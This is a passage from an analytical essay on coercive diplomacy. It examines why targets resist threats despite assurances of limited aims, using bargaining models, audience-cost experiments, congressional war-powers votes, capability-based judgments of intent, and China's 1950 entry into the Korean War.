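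Sechser's later model shows how even a weak target can benefit from refusing. The attacker doesn't know whether a war would harm the target a little (a tough target) or a lot (a weak one). Suppose the attacker has a 0.6 chance of winning something worth 1, and the harm from fighting would be 0.05 for a tough target and 0.25 for a weak one. In a single dispute, a weak target would give up as much as 0.85, because it expects to keep only 0.15 by fighting.

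If a second dispute may follow, counting half as much as the first, the weak target fights over a demand of 0.8, which it would have accepted in a single dispute. If it concedes, it keeps 0.2, but the attacker learns that it is weak and demands 0.85 the next time, so its total is 0.2 plus half of 0.15, or 0.275. If it fights, it gets 0.15, but the attacker believes it is tough and demands only 0.65 the next time, so its total is 0.15 plus half of 0.35, or 0.325.

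The attacker could avoid this war by asking for 0.75 or less, or by compensating the target for the damage to its reputation. Sechser argues that strong states tend to underestimate that damage and so offer too little.

Cebul and colleagues think the target's reasoning is simpler. The target expects the attacker to make intolerable demands whether or not it gives in, so it gains nothing by conceding and may as well hold on to what it has. Unlike Sechser's explanation, theirs doesn't require the target to believe that fighting now, even if it loses, will reduce later demands.

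In both explanations, targets resist because they fear later demands, and some evidence supports this. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, used data on more than 200 threats and found that targets gave in more readily when the attacker was less able to start another dispute. Cebul and colleagues summarize the study as also finding that targets were more likely to resist an attacker that was nearby, had a record of aggression toward them or could project power over long distances. A nearby attacker can carry out its threat more easily, so it should have met less resistance if the credibility of the threat determined whether targets gave in.

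### Extreme means and presumed ends

In 2013, the political scientist Max Abrahms identified a similar trade-off in terrorism. Terrorists who escalate make their threats more credible, but they also make governments doubt that the attacks would stop if their demands were met. Abrahms attributes this doubt to a mental shortcut by which people infer extreme ends from extreme means. Cebul and colleagues object that, in his account, an attacker cannot make its threats more credible without weakening its assurances. They also say they can explain the problem without relying on psychology.

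Observers who infer unlimited aims from extreme violence are sometimes right, since attackers with unlimited aims probably use it more often. The inference misleads when something other than the attacker's aims dictates the means. For example, an attacker may need its largest bomb only because the plant it wants to destroy is deep underground.

Terrorist groups are also much weaker than the governments they attack, so power can't be why governments disbelieve them. If Abrahms is right, a strong state that uses mild means should find it fairly easy to reassure its target, but mild means would help much less if power itself is the problem.

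### Could the threats be the problem after all?

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain gives a rival explanation in *Cheap Threats* (2016). The United States has reduced the burden of using force by relying on volunteer soldiers, contractors, drones, precision weapons, help from allies and borrowed money. She argues that because it can now make threats with little sacrifice or risk, they no longer show that it cares enough to see a fight through. She finds that American threats succeeded 55 percent of the time during the Cold War and 25 percent afterward.

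Sechser doubts the comparison because it rests on only 19 cases, and he questions three of the Cold War successes. A nuclear threat against China in 1953 may never have reached Beijing. He attributes Syria's withdrawal from Jordan in 1970 to breakdowns and Jordanian resistance. The bombing of North Vietnam in 1972 led to an agreement that Hanoi had accepted in almost the same form three months earlier. Without these three successes, the Cold War rate falls to 27 percent. Sechser also asks why anyone would doubt a state's willingness to use force if doing so is little burden to it. Chamberlain answers that adversaries expect such a state to "drop a few bombs and go home". Sechser replies that they expect this because long ground wars are still a heavy burden.

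Other scholars, among them Robert Jervis, have argued that adversaries misread American power or resolve. An assurance of limited aims would do little to correct either mistake, and might do harm by reinforcing the target's hope that the attacker will soon leave.

Sechser's bargaining model suggests another possible reason, that strong states ask for too much. In the example above, an attacker with a war cost of 0.1 will risk the high demand, which only a weak target accepts, as long as it puts the chance of a tough target below about 57 percent. If the attacker is stronger, so that its own cost falls to 0.05 and the target's costs rise by a fifth, that threshold rises to about 69 percent. Its demands then fail more often, even if the target trusts it to stop once it has what it asked for. The model also implies, against the usual view, that threats succeed more often against targets known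 to be resolved, because attackers ask less of them.

These explanations call for different remedies:

| Explanation | Why the target refuses | What should make it give in |
|---|---|---|
| Weak assurance | It expects punishment or new demands whatever it does | Evidence that the attacker will stop |
| Reputation | It expects giving in to invite larger demands | A smaller demand, a side payment, or limits on the attacker's ability to return |
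| Shifting power | Giving in would leave it too weak to resist later | A concession that leaves the balance of power alone |
| Extreme means | It infers extreme aims from extreme violence | Milder means |
| Cheap or misread threats | It expects the attacker to give up | A costlier or clearer threat |
| Excessive demands | Giving in would be worse than war | A smaller demand |

Success rates can't show which of these explanations is right, because they all predict failure. Broken assurances are also poor evidence, because a target that expects to be cheated usually won't concede in the first place. Records of what the target's leaders said in private would help more, but they can conflict. Days before the American invasion of 2003, members of the Iraqi elite told international nuclear inspectors that war was coming and that nothing they or the inspectors did would stop it, which fits the explanation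 that American assurances weren't credible. But Chamberlain presents evidence that Saddam Hussein himself expected the Americans to tire.

Pauly follows each government over time to see what changed just before it made concessions. A rise in the credibility of threats alone would count against his argument. In *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his book, he reports that concessions most closely followed increases in the credibility of assurances. This is better evidence than a success rate, but it comes from four governments, all with nuclear programs, and depends on his own ratings of what their leaders believed.

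Iran's behavior in 2003 fits Pauly's theory less well. Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work after the invasion of Iraq, although nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly answers that the concession was partial, that some of the work continued in secret, and that a severe enough threat can make even a doubtful promise worth gambling on. This is reasonable, but it makes his theory harder to refute, because he can attribute any concession made without an assurance to the severity of the threat.

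## Do public pledges of limited aims bind the leaders who make them?

Leaders usually announce limited aims in public, where their own voters can hear them. If those voters would punish a leader for going further, the announcement constrains the leader and is more credible than a promise that could be broken without penalty.

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, based a theory of crises on this kind of punishment, which he called an audience cost. In his model, two leaders in a public standoff can each attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down suffers audience costs, which grow as the confrontation goes on. Leaders who would suffer heavily are less likely to back down, and their opponents learn from this how serious they are. Fearon expected democracies to have the advantage because their leaders face stronger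 domestic audiences.

Snyder and Borghard (2011) explain in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that, in this theory, a public threat reveals resolve the leader already had. It can also commit a leader who would otherwise have backed down.

Fearon's leaders break their word by doing too little, whereas a leader who has pledged limited aims breaks it by doing too much. For the theory to cover that case, four things have to be true:

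1. The leader makes a public pledge that is clear enough to break.
2. Voters, or other people who can remove the leader, recognize a wider war as a breach.
3. They punish the breach by more than the leader gains from the wider war.
4. The target knows all this while it is still deciding whether to resist.

### How voters react when a leader goes further

Most experiments on audience costs test empty threats. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, also tested the opposite breach, in which a leader promises to stay out of a conflict and then goes in. Quek calls the penalty for this a "Type II" audience cost. They adapted a 2007 survey experiment by the political scientist Michael Tomz, who found that approval of a president was 16 percentage points lower when the president made an empty threat than when the president stayed out from the start.

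Levy and colleagues recruited 2,226 Americans online in the summer of 2014. Everyone read that one foreign country had invaded another. Some then read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and others that he had threatened to send troops if the attack continued. The attack continued, and the president either sent troops or didn't. When he broke his word, some respondents also read that he had new information about American interests and that military experts agreed with the change. The table gives the share who approved of how the president handled the crisis.

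| | President sent no troops | President sent troops |
|---|---|---|
| Had promised to stay out | 51% | 41%, or 51% if he cited new information |
| Had threatened to go in | 29%, or 65% if he cited new information | 53% |

Levy and colleagues isolated the effect of the broken promise by comparing the two groups that read about troops going in. Approval was 12 points lower if the president had promised to stay out (95 percent confidence interval, 4 to 19). The equivalent drop for a broken threat was 22 points, so respondents punished a president about half as much for breaking a promise to stay out as for failing to carry out a threat.

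The top row shows the different choice facing a president who has already promised to stay out. He gets 51 percent approval if he keeps the promise and 41 percent if he breaks it. If he breaks it and cites new information, his approval is 51 percent, the same as if he had kept it.

Some respondents seem to have excused the president by assuming that he had new information. Among those who had read nothing about new information, the share who assumed this was 8 percentage points higher when he went in after promising to stay out than when he backed down from a threat. Levy and colleagues also suspect that people read an implied "at this time" into a promise to stay out, while a threat specifies the act that will trigger it, but they didn't test different wordings.

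Even the 12-point penalty may be too high. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in summer 2021. Respondents again punished a president who backed down from a threat, but they were no less supportive of one who went to war after promising not to.

The scenario also probably makes the theory look stronger than it would for a limited strike, because a president who promised to stay out and then sends troops has plainly changed course. If he had promised to bomb only one weapons plant, he could widen the bombing a few buildings at a time, and voters may never agree on when he broke his word.

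### When the penalty is large enough

Suppose a leader expects a wider war to raise approval by 15 points if it succeeds and lower it by 20 if it fails. If the leader has made no pledge, widening the war raises expected approval when the chance of success is above 57 percent. If breaking a pledge would lower approval by a further 12 points, that threshold rises to 91 percent, and the pledge restrains the leader substantially. If new information cuts the penalty to 2 points, the threshold falls to 63 percent and the pledge hardly matters.

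Voters may also forgive a breach that ends in victory. If they impose the 12-point penalty only when the wider war fails, the threshold is 68 percent. Levy and colleagues didn't tell respondents how the intervention turned out, so their results can't show how much a victory would reduce the penalty.

The approval figures for success and failure are invented, but the example shows why a pledge restrains a strong attacker least. A leader with a 95 percent chance of winning would widen the war in all of these cases. A leader with a 65 percent chance would hold back if the full penalty applied, but that leader's target already had less to fear.

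In an experiment reported in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) found that a president's approval was highest after a foreign state made a concession. A leader whose target has visibly conceded therefore has a domestic reason to stop and take the credit, but a target that merely absorbs an air raid doesn't give the leader a concession to show voters.

### Ways out of a pledge

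Leaders seldom say anything clear enough to bind them. Snyder and Borghard cite a study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found no threat that created a new commitment. Leaders hinted at "grave consequences" and left the time, place and nature of the response open, because they wanted to learn more about the opponent before committing themselves. If they later backed down, they could say that the opponent's act wasn't the kind they had meant, or that they would respond some other way.

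A pledge of restraint can be just as loose. Abraham Lincoln promised in his first inaugural address not to invade the Southern states. In April 1861, after Confederate forces bombarded Fort Sumter, he wrote that he did not intend to invade Virginia "as I understand the word invasion". Two months later he called the war councils that authorized an attack on Manassas Junction, in Virginia.

Fort Sumter also shows how the other side can give a leader an excuse to break the pledge. If a target retaliates and kills some of the attacker's soldiers, the attacker's leader has new and very persuasive information to justify going further. The leader has often also threatened to answer retaliation with more force, as Hegseth did in June 2025, and must then either back down from that threat or break the pledge of limited aims. If the figures from Levy and colleagues carry over to this situation, backing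 down is worse for the leader at home. Snyder and Borghard add that voters care about national honor whether or not the leader has made a threat.

Weaker excuses may also work. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) found that a president could reduce the penalty for an empty threat by saying that backing down was "in America's interest". Even Democrats accepted this from Donald Trump, despite doubting his credibility. A leader could as easily give the same reason for going beyond the limited aims he had pledged.

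Public support for a leader often rises when fighting starts, which political scientists call the rally effect. While the leader is deciding in those weeks whether to widen the war, this added support can offset the penalty for breaking a pledge.

### The broken promise or the war itself?

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Voters cared much more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched what the leader had said. Audience costs played a minor part in a few cases, all involving publics that were already hawkish. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

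Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who would be punished severely for bluffing don't bluff, so historians should rarely see the punishment. This is a fair point and one reason researchers turned to experiments. But fear of punishment should still be visible in how leaders behave during a crisis, and Snyder and Borghard looked for that too.

Their argument implies that a pledge of limited aims matters only to voters who could accept a wider war but dislike a broken promise. Voters who want a wider war won't punish a leader for delivering one, and those who oppose it will punish the leader even if there was no pledge. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger 2016) draws a related distinction between the penalty for inconsistency and a "belligerence cost", which voters impose on a leader for threatening force in the first place.

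In his victory speech in November 2024, Trump said he would stop wars, not start them. He went to war with Iran in 2026, and that June AP (2026) reported a poll in which 65 percent of Americans disapproved of his handling of Iran, despite a new deal, while his overall approval held at 37 percent. The poll doesn't show how much of that disapproval concerned a broken promise and how much concerned the war itself. Either way, the prospect of disapproval hadn't kept him from going to war, and the US Constitution bars him from running for president again.

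### Does the target expect the penalty?

Voters' anger can reassure a target only if the target expects it. According to the course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg tested the theory of audience costs by examining great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. He asked whether the other side understood that a democratic leader would find it hard to back down.

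Fearon used President Kennedy's televised speech during the Cuban missile crisis to illustrate his theory of audience costs, so the theory should fit that case well. But *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) cites Trachtenberg's evidence that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not seriously consider American domestic politics.

In October 2025, Takei and colleagues ran their own experiment with 1,404 Americans, whose country was the target of the threat. Respondents read about a foreign country in dispute with the United States over an American base in a neighboring state. In some versions, the foreign country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing. Respondents judged whether that country's people would approve of their leader. The share who expected approval was 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat than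 when the leader had made no threat, so respondents did expect the leader to lose support at home.

This finding is more encouraging than the history, but ordinary Americans may imagine voters punishing a leader more easily than a dictator does. The experiment was also about an empty threat, and people who expect the public to punish a leader for weakness may not expect it to punish one for a successful war.

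A target's government can at least see whether the attacker's public dislikes a war. In November 2026 Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, covered an American survey under the headline *Poll shows Americans three times more likely to reject candidates supporting war on Iran* (2026). Press TV has an obvious interest in publicizing such a poll, and its coverage doesn't mean that Iran's leaders expected the poll to restrain Trump.

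The target also has to consider whether the leader can keep the pledge. McManus found in *Statements of resolve* that American presidents' statements of resolve influenced adversaries only when the president had the military and political ability to follow through. Stopping a war takes little military ability, but it can take a lot of political strength if the leader's own party wants to continue.

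Even a penalty that the target fully expects may not address its main worry. Moon and Souva (2016) argue in *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems* that audience costs can help when two sides lack information about each other, but that theory gives no reason to expect them to matter when the main difficulty is a commitment problem. In principle, a big enough penalty would solve that problem too by removing the reason to break the promise, but probably only while the leader who made the promise stays in office.

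### Limits set by legislatures

A legislature can bind a leader more firmly than public opinion can if its vote has legal force. Section 5(c) of the US War Powers Resolution of 1973 allows Congress to use a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president does not sign, to order American forces out of a conflict it has not authorized. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a similar provision in another law, and many lawyers have since doubted that such an order binds the president.

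In June 2026 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 208 to curb Trump's war powers over Iran, a measure that ABC News' *House delivers rebuke to Trump with vote to end Iran war* (2026) described as largely symbolic. By September both chambers had passed a concurrent resolution directing him to end the war, according to *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* (DeCamp, 2026), an article for the advocacy site Antiwar.com. The war evidently continued anyway, because the Senate rejected a further resolution on 24 September by 50 to 49. Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026) records that it rejected another on 19 November by 51 to 48.

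Congress can pass a joint resolution instead, which has the force of law, but the president can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a president with 34 loyal senators out of 100 can keep a war going. A failed vote may weaken an assurance of limited aims, because it shows the target that the legislature won't enforce it.

Congress has more power over money. In mid-1973 it attached a ban on American combat in Indochina to spending bills that President Nixon needed, and the bombing of Cambodia stopped on the deadline, 15 August. The ban was a far better guarantee of restraint than any presidential statement. But Pauly's assurance dilemma applies to laws too. The ban also removed the threat to resume bombing if North Vietnam broke that January's peace agreement, and North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975.

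A legislature can also write limits into its permission to use force before the first strike. In September 2013, a Senate committee approved a draft authorization for force against Syria that allowed at most 90 days and no ground combat troops, though the full Senate never voted on it. A president who planned a long war would have good reason to resist such limits, so the target would learn more from a president's acceptance of them than from a promise made afterwards.

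Laws can be vague too. The resolution that failed in November 2026 exempted forces needed to defend the United States, and almost any president who wanted to widen a war would say the expansion was defensive.

### Can autocrats make such pledges?

Audience costs don't seem to depend much on elections, so autocrats may be able to use them too. The political scientists Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found in 2012 that threats by democracies succeeded no more often than threats by other states. Takei and colleagues found that respondents expected almost the same penalty for an empty threat whether the foreign leader was elected (27 points) or a dictator (30 points). They also cite experiments in China and Russia in which citizens disapproved of leaders who backed down.

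Those results concern threats, and an autocrat can get out of a pledge of restraint more easily. When Vladimir Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, he said that Russia did not plan to occupy Ukrainian territory. Eight days later, Russia made it a crime to spread what the state deemed false information about its armed forces. In September, it declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia. Russians had no safe way to hold Putin to his February pledge.

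Control of the press can also make it easier for an autocrat to stop a war that he decides has gone far enough, because he can declare victory with less fear of contradiction than an elected leader. The target may benefit from this but can't rely on it, because the same control can make it easier for him to continue the war.

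## Do targets judge aims by military capabilities or by declarations?

A target can judge an attacker's aims by its forces rather than its promises. It can count aircraft and troops, see where they are and work out what they could do next. Scholars disagree about how much a target can learn from this and whether leaders actually judge adversaries this way.

John Mearsheimer's theory of offensive realism holds that because another state's intentions are hard to know, a prudent state assumes the worst and plans against what its rival is able to do. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) summarizes the theory as making a state's aggressiveness essentially a function of its power. If the theory is right, a target should give no weight to a declaration of limited aims. It should give little more to restraint, because an attacker that holds its forces back today still has them tomorrow.

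But assuming the worst can also harm the target. In the earlier example of the bombed weapons plant, a target that assumes the worst sets *p*, the probability that the attacker's aims are limited, to zero. It then always resists, and loses 40 instead of 10 whenever the attacker wanted only to destroy the plant.

Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser think the type of forces a state buys can reveal something about its motives. Both start from the security dilemma, which arises because the steps a state takes to protect itself often make others less safe (*The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser 1997). Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem eases when defense has the advantage, and when the weapons needed for defense differ from those for attack. In the second case, a state that wants only security can buy forces that threaten nobody, and others can draw conclusions about its motives if it doesn't.

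The naval agreements of 1922 left Japan and the United States each able to defend its home waters but poorly placed to attack the other's. Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. Washington had reason to worry when Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the arrangement.

A target that is already being bombed knows the attacker is on the offensive. To judge the attacker's aims, the target has to distinguish forces that can only destroy a building from forces that can seize a capital.

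### What three governments looked at

Yarhi-Milo proposed another account, the selective attention thesis. She argues that leaders rely on vivid personal impressions and their existing beliefs, while intelligence services rely on what they know best, usually the adversary's weapons. She tests this in her article and a later book, *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), on British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and on the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union.

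For the article, she reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. She checked whether views of the adversary changed when its forces or behavior changed, and what evidence people cited for those views. She examined leaders and intelligence services separately.

German rearmament turned a much weaker military into a stronger one within a few years. This alarmed British leaders, but they seldom cited it as their main evidence of what Hitler wanted. Neville Chamberlain relied heavily on his meetings with Hitler in September 1938, and wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon". Britain's military chiefs estimated the danger from the pace of German rearmament, and in April 1938 they thought Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942.

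In February 1978, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, gave him a table that sorted Soviet behavior into benign, neutral and malignant. The table left out Soviet weapons, although a large buildup was under way and would have supported Brzezinski's hawkish case. Carter did not conclude that the Soviet Union was expansionist until after it invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He took the invasion partly as a personal betrayal by Leonid Brezhnev, whom he had met six months earlier. US intelligence agencies, by contrast, based their forecasts on the military balance and expected Soviet policy to become more aggressive as the balance moved in Moscow's favor.

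Reagan's view of Soviet aims softened in 1988, before American officials saw any real fall in Soviet strength. He changed his mind because of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan, Mikhail Gorbachev's domestic reforms, and four summits that had left him thinking of Gorbachev as a friend. The intelligence agencies kept treating Gorbachev's initiatives as tactics until mid-1989.

Yarhi-Milo judged how well the record fitted each account, rather than counting how often each kind of evidence came up. She found weak support in all three cases for the idea that leaders infer intentions from military strength. The idea that they infer intentions from costly actions, such as invasions and withdrawals, had moderate support in the American cases and mixed support in the British one. She rated support for her own account as strong in all three.

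An earlier chapter of hers, *Intent from an International Politics Perspective*, used about 20,000 documents on the same cases and found the strongest support for behavior. The later work gives more weight to how often colleagues disagreed about what the same behavior meant:

| Event | More hostile reading | Milder reading |
|---|---|---|
| Germany sends troops into the Rhineland, 1936 | Foreign secretary Anthony Eden; senior diplomat Robert Vansittart | Chamberlain |
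| Soviet Union intervenes in Ethiopia, 1978 | Brzezinski | Carter; secretary of state Cyrus Vance |
| Soviet Union invades Afghanistan, 1979 | Carter; Brzezinski | Vance |
| Soviet Union starts to leave Afghanistan, 1988 | Former defense secretary Caspar Weinberger | Reagan; secretary of state George Shultz |

These cases differ from judging an attacker's aims during a bombing raid. Yarhi-Milo studied how democracies judged another state's long-term goals in peacetime, when they had time to argue. Her governments also already regarded the other state as a major threat, so military strength may have had much of its effect before her cases begin, by influencing which states' intentions they debated.

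She does expect leaders to rely more on personal impressions when information is scarce or contradictory, or when they are under stress. These conditions are likely during an air raid, but few leaders under attack meet the attacker's leaders that week.

### When the force could do more than its mission

An attacker's capabilities can matter to a target even if they are no evidence of aims, because they affect how much the target would lose by wrongly believing that those aims are limited. In the weapons plant example, the target put the chance that the attacker had limited aims at 0.4 and resisted, because it would lose 100 if it accepted a strike from an attacker with unlimited aims.

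Now suppose the attacker has sent only a few bombers and has no army within weeks of the border. An attacker with unlimited aims would have to bring in more forces, and the target would see them coming and could still change course. If this reduces the loss from trusting an attacker with unlimited aims to 75, and the other figures stay the same, accepting is better whenever *p* is above about 0.14. At 0.4 the target accepts, even if it gives the attacker's assurances no weight, because its expected loss is 49 if it accepts and 58 if it doesn't.

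Mearsheimer's argument is strongest when a force is too small to topple the target's government. That limit reassures the target, whatever the force's commander wants.

Attackers often want a larger force for reasons unrelated to conquest. Bombers may need escorts, tankers and rescue teams. If the target has missiles, the attacker needs air defenses around its own bases and its allies' cities. It may also want enough forces in reserve to carry out its threats if the target retaliates. Commanders may also ask for extra equipment in case some of it fails. In 1980 the United States sent eight helicopters to rescue hostages in Iran and gave up when only five still worked, one fewer than the plan required.

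Suppose nine in ten limited attackers, and all unlimited ones, bring a force big enough for a long war. Seeing that force lowers *p* only from 0.4 to 0.375, so the target learns almost nothing about aims. It could again lose the full 100 by guessing wrong, so it resists. An honest attacker that brings a large force to protect its pilots therefore makes itself harder to trust.

Some parts of a build-up are more informative about an attacker's aims than others. Tankers and missile defenses are useful whether the bombing lasts one night or three months. Bridging equipment, fuel dumps and field hospitals near a land border are little use for an air raid, so a target that sees them has more reason for alarm. Their absence is reassuring only if the attacker couldn't bring them up quickly. Iran's leaders had to interpret a build-up before February 2026, as Mao had to interpret an advancing army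 in Korea in 1950.

### Strikes on air defenses

Attacks on air defenses are especially ambiguous. An attacker that wants to destroy one plant may first have to disable the radars and missile batteries that threaten its bombers, and an attacker planning months of bombing would start the same way. In September 2007, Israeli aircraft reportedly disabled a Syrian radar site on their way to bomb a nuclear reactor, and returned home the same night. In January 1991, American helicopters destroyed two Iraqi radar sites, and the bombing that followed lasted about six weeks.

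In the first hour, then, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so *p* stays at 0.4. But the target now has more to lose if the raid is the start of a war, because its defenses are weaker. It may also lose the radars and command links it needs to see whether the bombers have turned for home, just when it has to decide how to respond. Commanders who expect to lose their missiles within hours will want to fire them before that happens.

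The target learns more the next day. A limited attacker needs a corridor to the plant for a few hours, while an unlimited one needs most of the country's airspace for weeks. Suppose limited attackers hit defenses far from the corridor one time in five, perhaps because they fear a mobile battery, and unlimited attackers do so four times in five. If the target sees such strikes that day, *p* falls from 0.4 to about 0.14. If it sees none, *p* rises to about 0.73.

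An attacker can make this evidence clearer by jamming radars instead of destroying them. Jamming leaves the target able to defend itself again the next day, which is a disadvantage for an attacker that plans to return. It is also riskier for the aircrews, because a jammed battery may recover while they are still overhead. Announcing the flight corridor beforehand would show the target's gunners where to aim, but the attacker can afterwards list the batteries it hit and explain why, and the target can check the list.

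### Errors on the target's side

Even a clear signal may fail if the target's leaders have already made up their minds. Those who think the attacker wants to destroy them may dismiss restraint as a trick or a result of the attacker's troubles at home. Weinberger saw the Soviet Union accept an arms treaty on American terms and leave Afghanistan, and wrote in 1990 that neither meant it had given up its aggressive designs. He apparently considered each act equally likely whether or not the Soviet Union still had those designs.

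Yarhi-Milo draws on psychological research which found that people give extra weight to information that is concrete, close and emotionally charged. This probably works against an attacker that is trying to show restraint, because a burning ministry or the death of a colleague is much harder to overlook than troops that stayed in barracks or power stations that are still standing.

An intelligence service is more likely to notice the troops, but it can miscount them. British intelligence underestimated the German military until about 1936, then exaggerated its abilities until early 1939. American agencies overestimated Soviet forces in the 1980s. Yarhi-Milo also found that the American estimates were circular. Analysts assumed hostile intentions when they projected future Soviet forces, then used the projections as evidence of those intentions. Analysts who expect an invasion may similarly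 count a tanker squadron as part of it.

A correct count of forces may not change the leader's mind either, because intelligence estimates had at most a marginal effect on leaders' views of intentions in all three cases. Carter's CIA director, Stansfield Turner, said he had to accept that a president who had met Brezhnev might understand Brezhnev better than the agency did. An attacker may therefore need to persuade the analysts by keeping ground troops out and the leader by sending a message from someone the leader knows.

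A target can help by saying what would convince it. Reagan asked Gorbachev for particular acts, including leaving Afghanistan and letting certain people emigrate, and was impressed when Gorbachev responded. But the test has to be one that a hostile state would fail. In 1937 the British ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, was reluctant to believe Germany had aggressive intentions toward Britain unless it renounced the two countries' 1935 naval agreement. Germany did not do so until April 1939, after taking Austria and occupying Prague. A government under bombardment might do better to ask for two days without strikes on its capital, which an attacker racing to topple it would find hard to grant.

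### Do words ever count?

Leaders sometimes believe assurances that a dishonest government could give just as easily as an honest one, though the simplest version of signaling theory implies that they should ignore them. Chamberlain believed Hitler's private assurances about Czechoslovakia, which were false. Shultz believed the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, who told him privately in September 1987 that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, which was true. These cases show that assurances can influence leaders, but they don't show that leaders can tell which ones to trust.

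A state's statements are better evidence of its aims when they count against it. In 1934 Vansittart urged his colleagues to "listen to the Germans themselves", whose speeches, broadcasts and books he took as warnings of expansion. A state with limited aims has little reason to make such statements. If an attacker's ministers speculate in public about a new government for the target, the target learns more from that speculation than from an official denial that the attacker wants one.

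An assurance can also make later acts easier to interpret. Chamberlain could reconcile the annexations of Austria and the Sudetenland with Hitler's stated aim of uniting ethnic Germans, but not the occupation of Prague in March 1939. He told his Cabinet that Britain could no longer rely on any assurance from the Nazi leaders, partly because Hitler had broken earlier ones.

This kind of check is harder when a state is deliberately ambiguous, as the abstract of a 2026 talk at the American Academy in Berlin described recent US foreign policy. An attacker with limited aims should want to state them precisely, because it expects its actions to match. If the attacker says it is striking only the plant and the batteries that protect it, the target may be able to tell by the next morning if that is false, but it cannot check a statement that the attacker seeks no wider conflict in the same way.

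## Why did China enter the Korean War despite American assurances?

In the autumn of 1950, American officials repeatedly assured China that they had no designs on its territory, but China sent an army into Korea anyway. The case is unusually informative because historians can now read much of what China's leaders said to one another and to Stalin while they were deciding.

North Korea, supported by the Soviet Union, invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950 across the 38th parallel, which had divided the peninsula since 1945. Within two days the United States had entered the war on the South's side with the backing of the United Nations (UN). The People's Republic of China was less than a year old. Its leader, Mao Zedong, had won a civil war against Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists, who still held Taiwan, then usually called Formosa.

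### A broken promise over Taiwan

President Truman had already given China an assurance in January 1950, when he said that the United States would not pursue a course leading to "involvement in the civil conflict in China", as Time reported. On 27 June he sent the US Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait to keep the communists from invading the island. *New insights into Mao's initial strategic consideration towards the Korean War intervention* (Kim, 2016) notes that Beijing then denounced the January declaration as a lie. Truman could fairly answer that North Korea's attack had changed the circumstances, but China still had little reason to trust his next promise, because circumstances could change again.

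On 31 July General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces in Korea, flew to Taiwan with the commander of the Seventh Fleet to see Chiang, although America's Joint Chiefs of Staff had tried to dissuade him. Chiang announced that the talks had "laid the foundations for a joint defense of Formosa" (Alexander, *The Korean War*). Truman had not decided on a joint defense, but Beijing had to judge whether he or MacArthur was the better guide to American policy.

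At the start of September, Truman tried to repair the damage. "We do not want Formosa, or any part of Asia for ourselves," he said, according to the newspaper report *No War Unless Russia Wills* in Papers Past. American and South Korean troops then held only the south-eastern corner of the peninsula, around the port of Pusan, and could not threaten China on the ground.

### From restoring the border to unifying Korea

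That changed on 11 September, when Truman authorized UN forces to occupy North Korea, as Kim (2018) recounts from American records in *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited*. He allowed the advance only if no major Soviet or Chinese force had entered the North and neither government had announced that it intended to send one. Only South Korean troops were to operate along the border with Manchuria, China's industrial north-east.

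Four days later MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean front line. The North Korean army collapsed, and by 28 September UN forces had retaken Seoul. The United States could have stopped at the parallel and claimed success, but decided to unify Korea. In a paper for the National Archives, the historian William Stueck describes this as a change from containing North Korea to liberating it from communist rule.

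Washington seems to have wanted to keep its own troops away from China. In a letter of 3 October, quoted in a US Army history on Korean War Online, Secretary of Defense George Marshall told Secretary of State Dean Acheson that "as few United States troops as possible" should occupy the North once the fighting ended. Marshall had no obvious reason to mislead a colleague, so the later assurances about China's border were probably sincere. But American aims towards North Korea were now unlimited, and the assurances could work only if China believed that American aims towards China would stay limited after the North was gone.

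### Zhou Enlai's warning

The United States did not recognize Mao's government, so the two sides passed messages through Britain and India. On 27 September Archibald Nye, Britain's high commissioner in India, told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that the Americans didn't want their forces next to China's frontier. By Kim's account, Nye added that the UN command had no plans at that stage to advance past the 40th parallel, about 140 miles north of the 38th.

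Washington knew what China feared. On 29 September, the American ambassador in Moscow sent a telegram relaying a report from K. M. Panikkar, India's ambassador in Beijing (Kirk, 1950, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*). According to Panikkar, Chinese leaders were convinced that if American forces entered North Korea, their real purpose would be to carry the war into China and restore Chiang to power.

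On 1 October Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, said publicly that China would not stand idle if imperialists invaded its neighbor. China Mail's *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950) reported his statement below the news that South Korean troops had already crossed the parallel.

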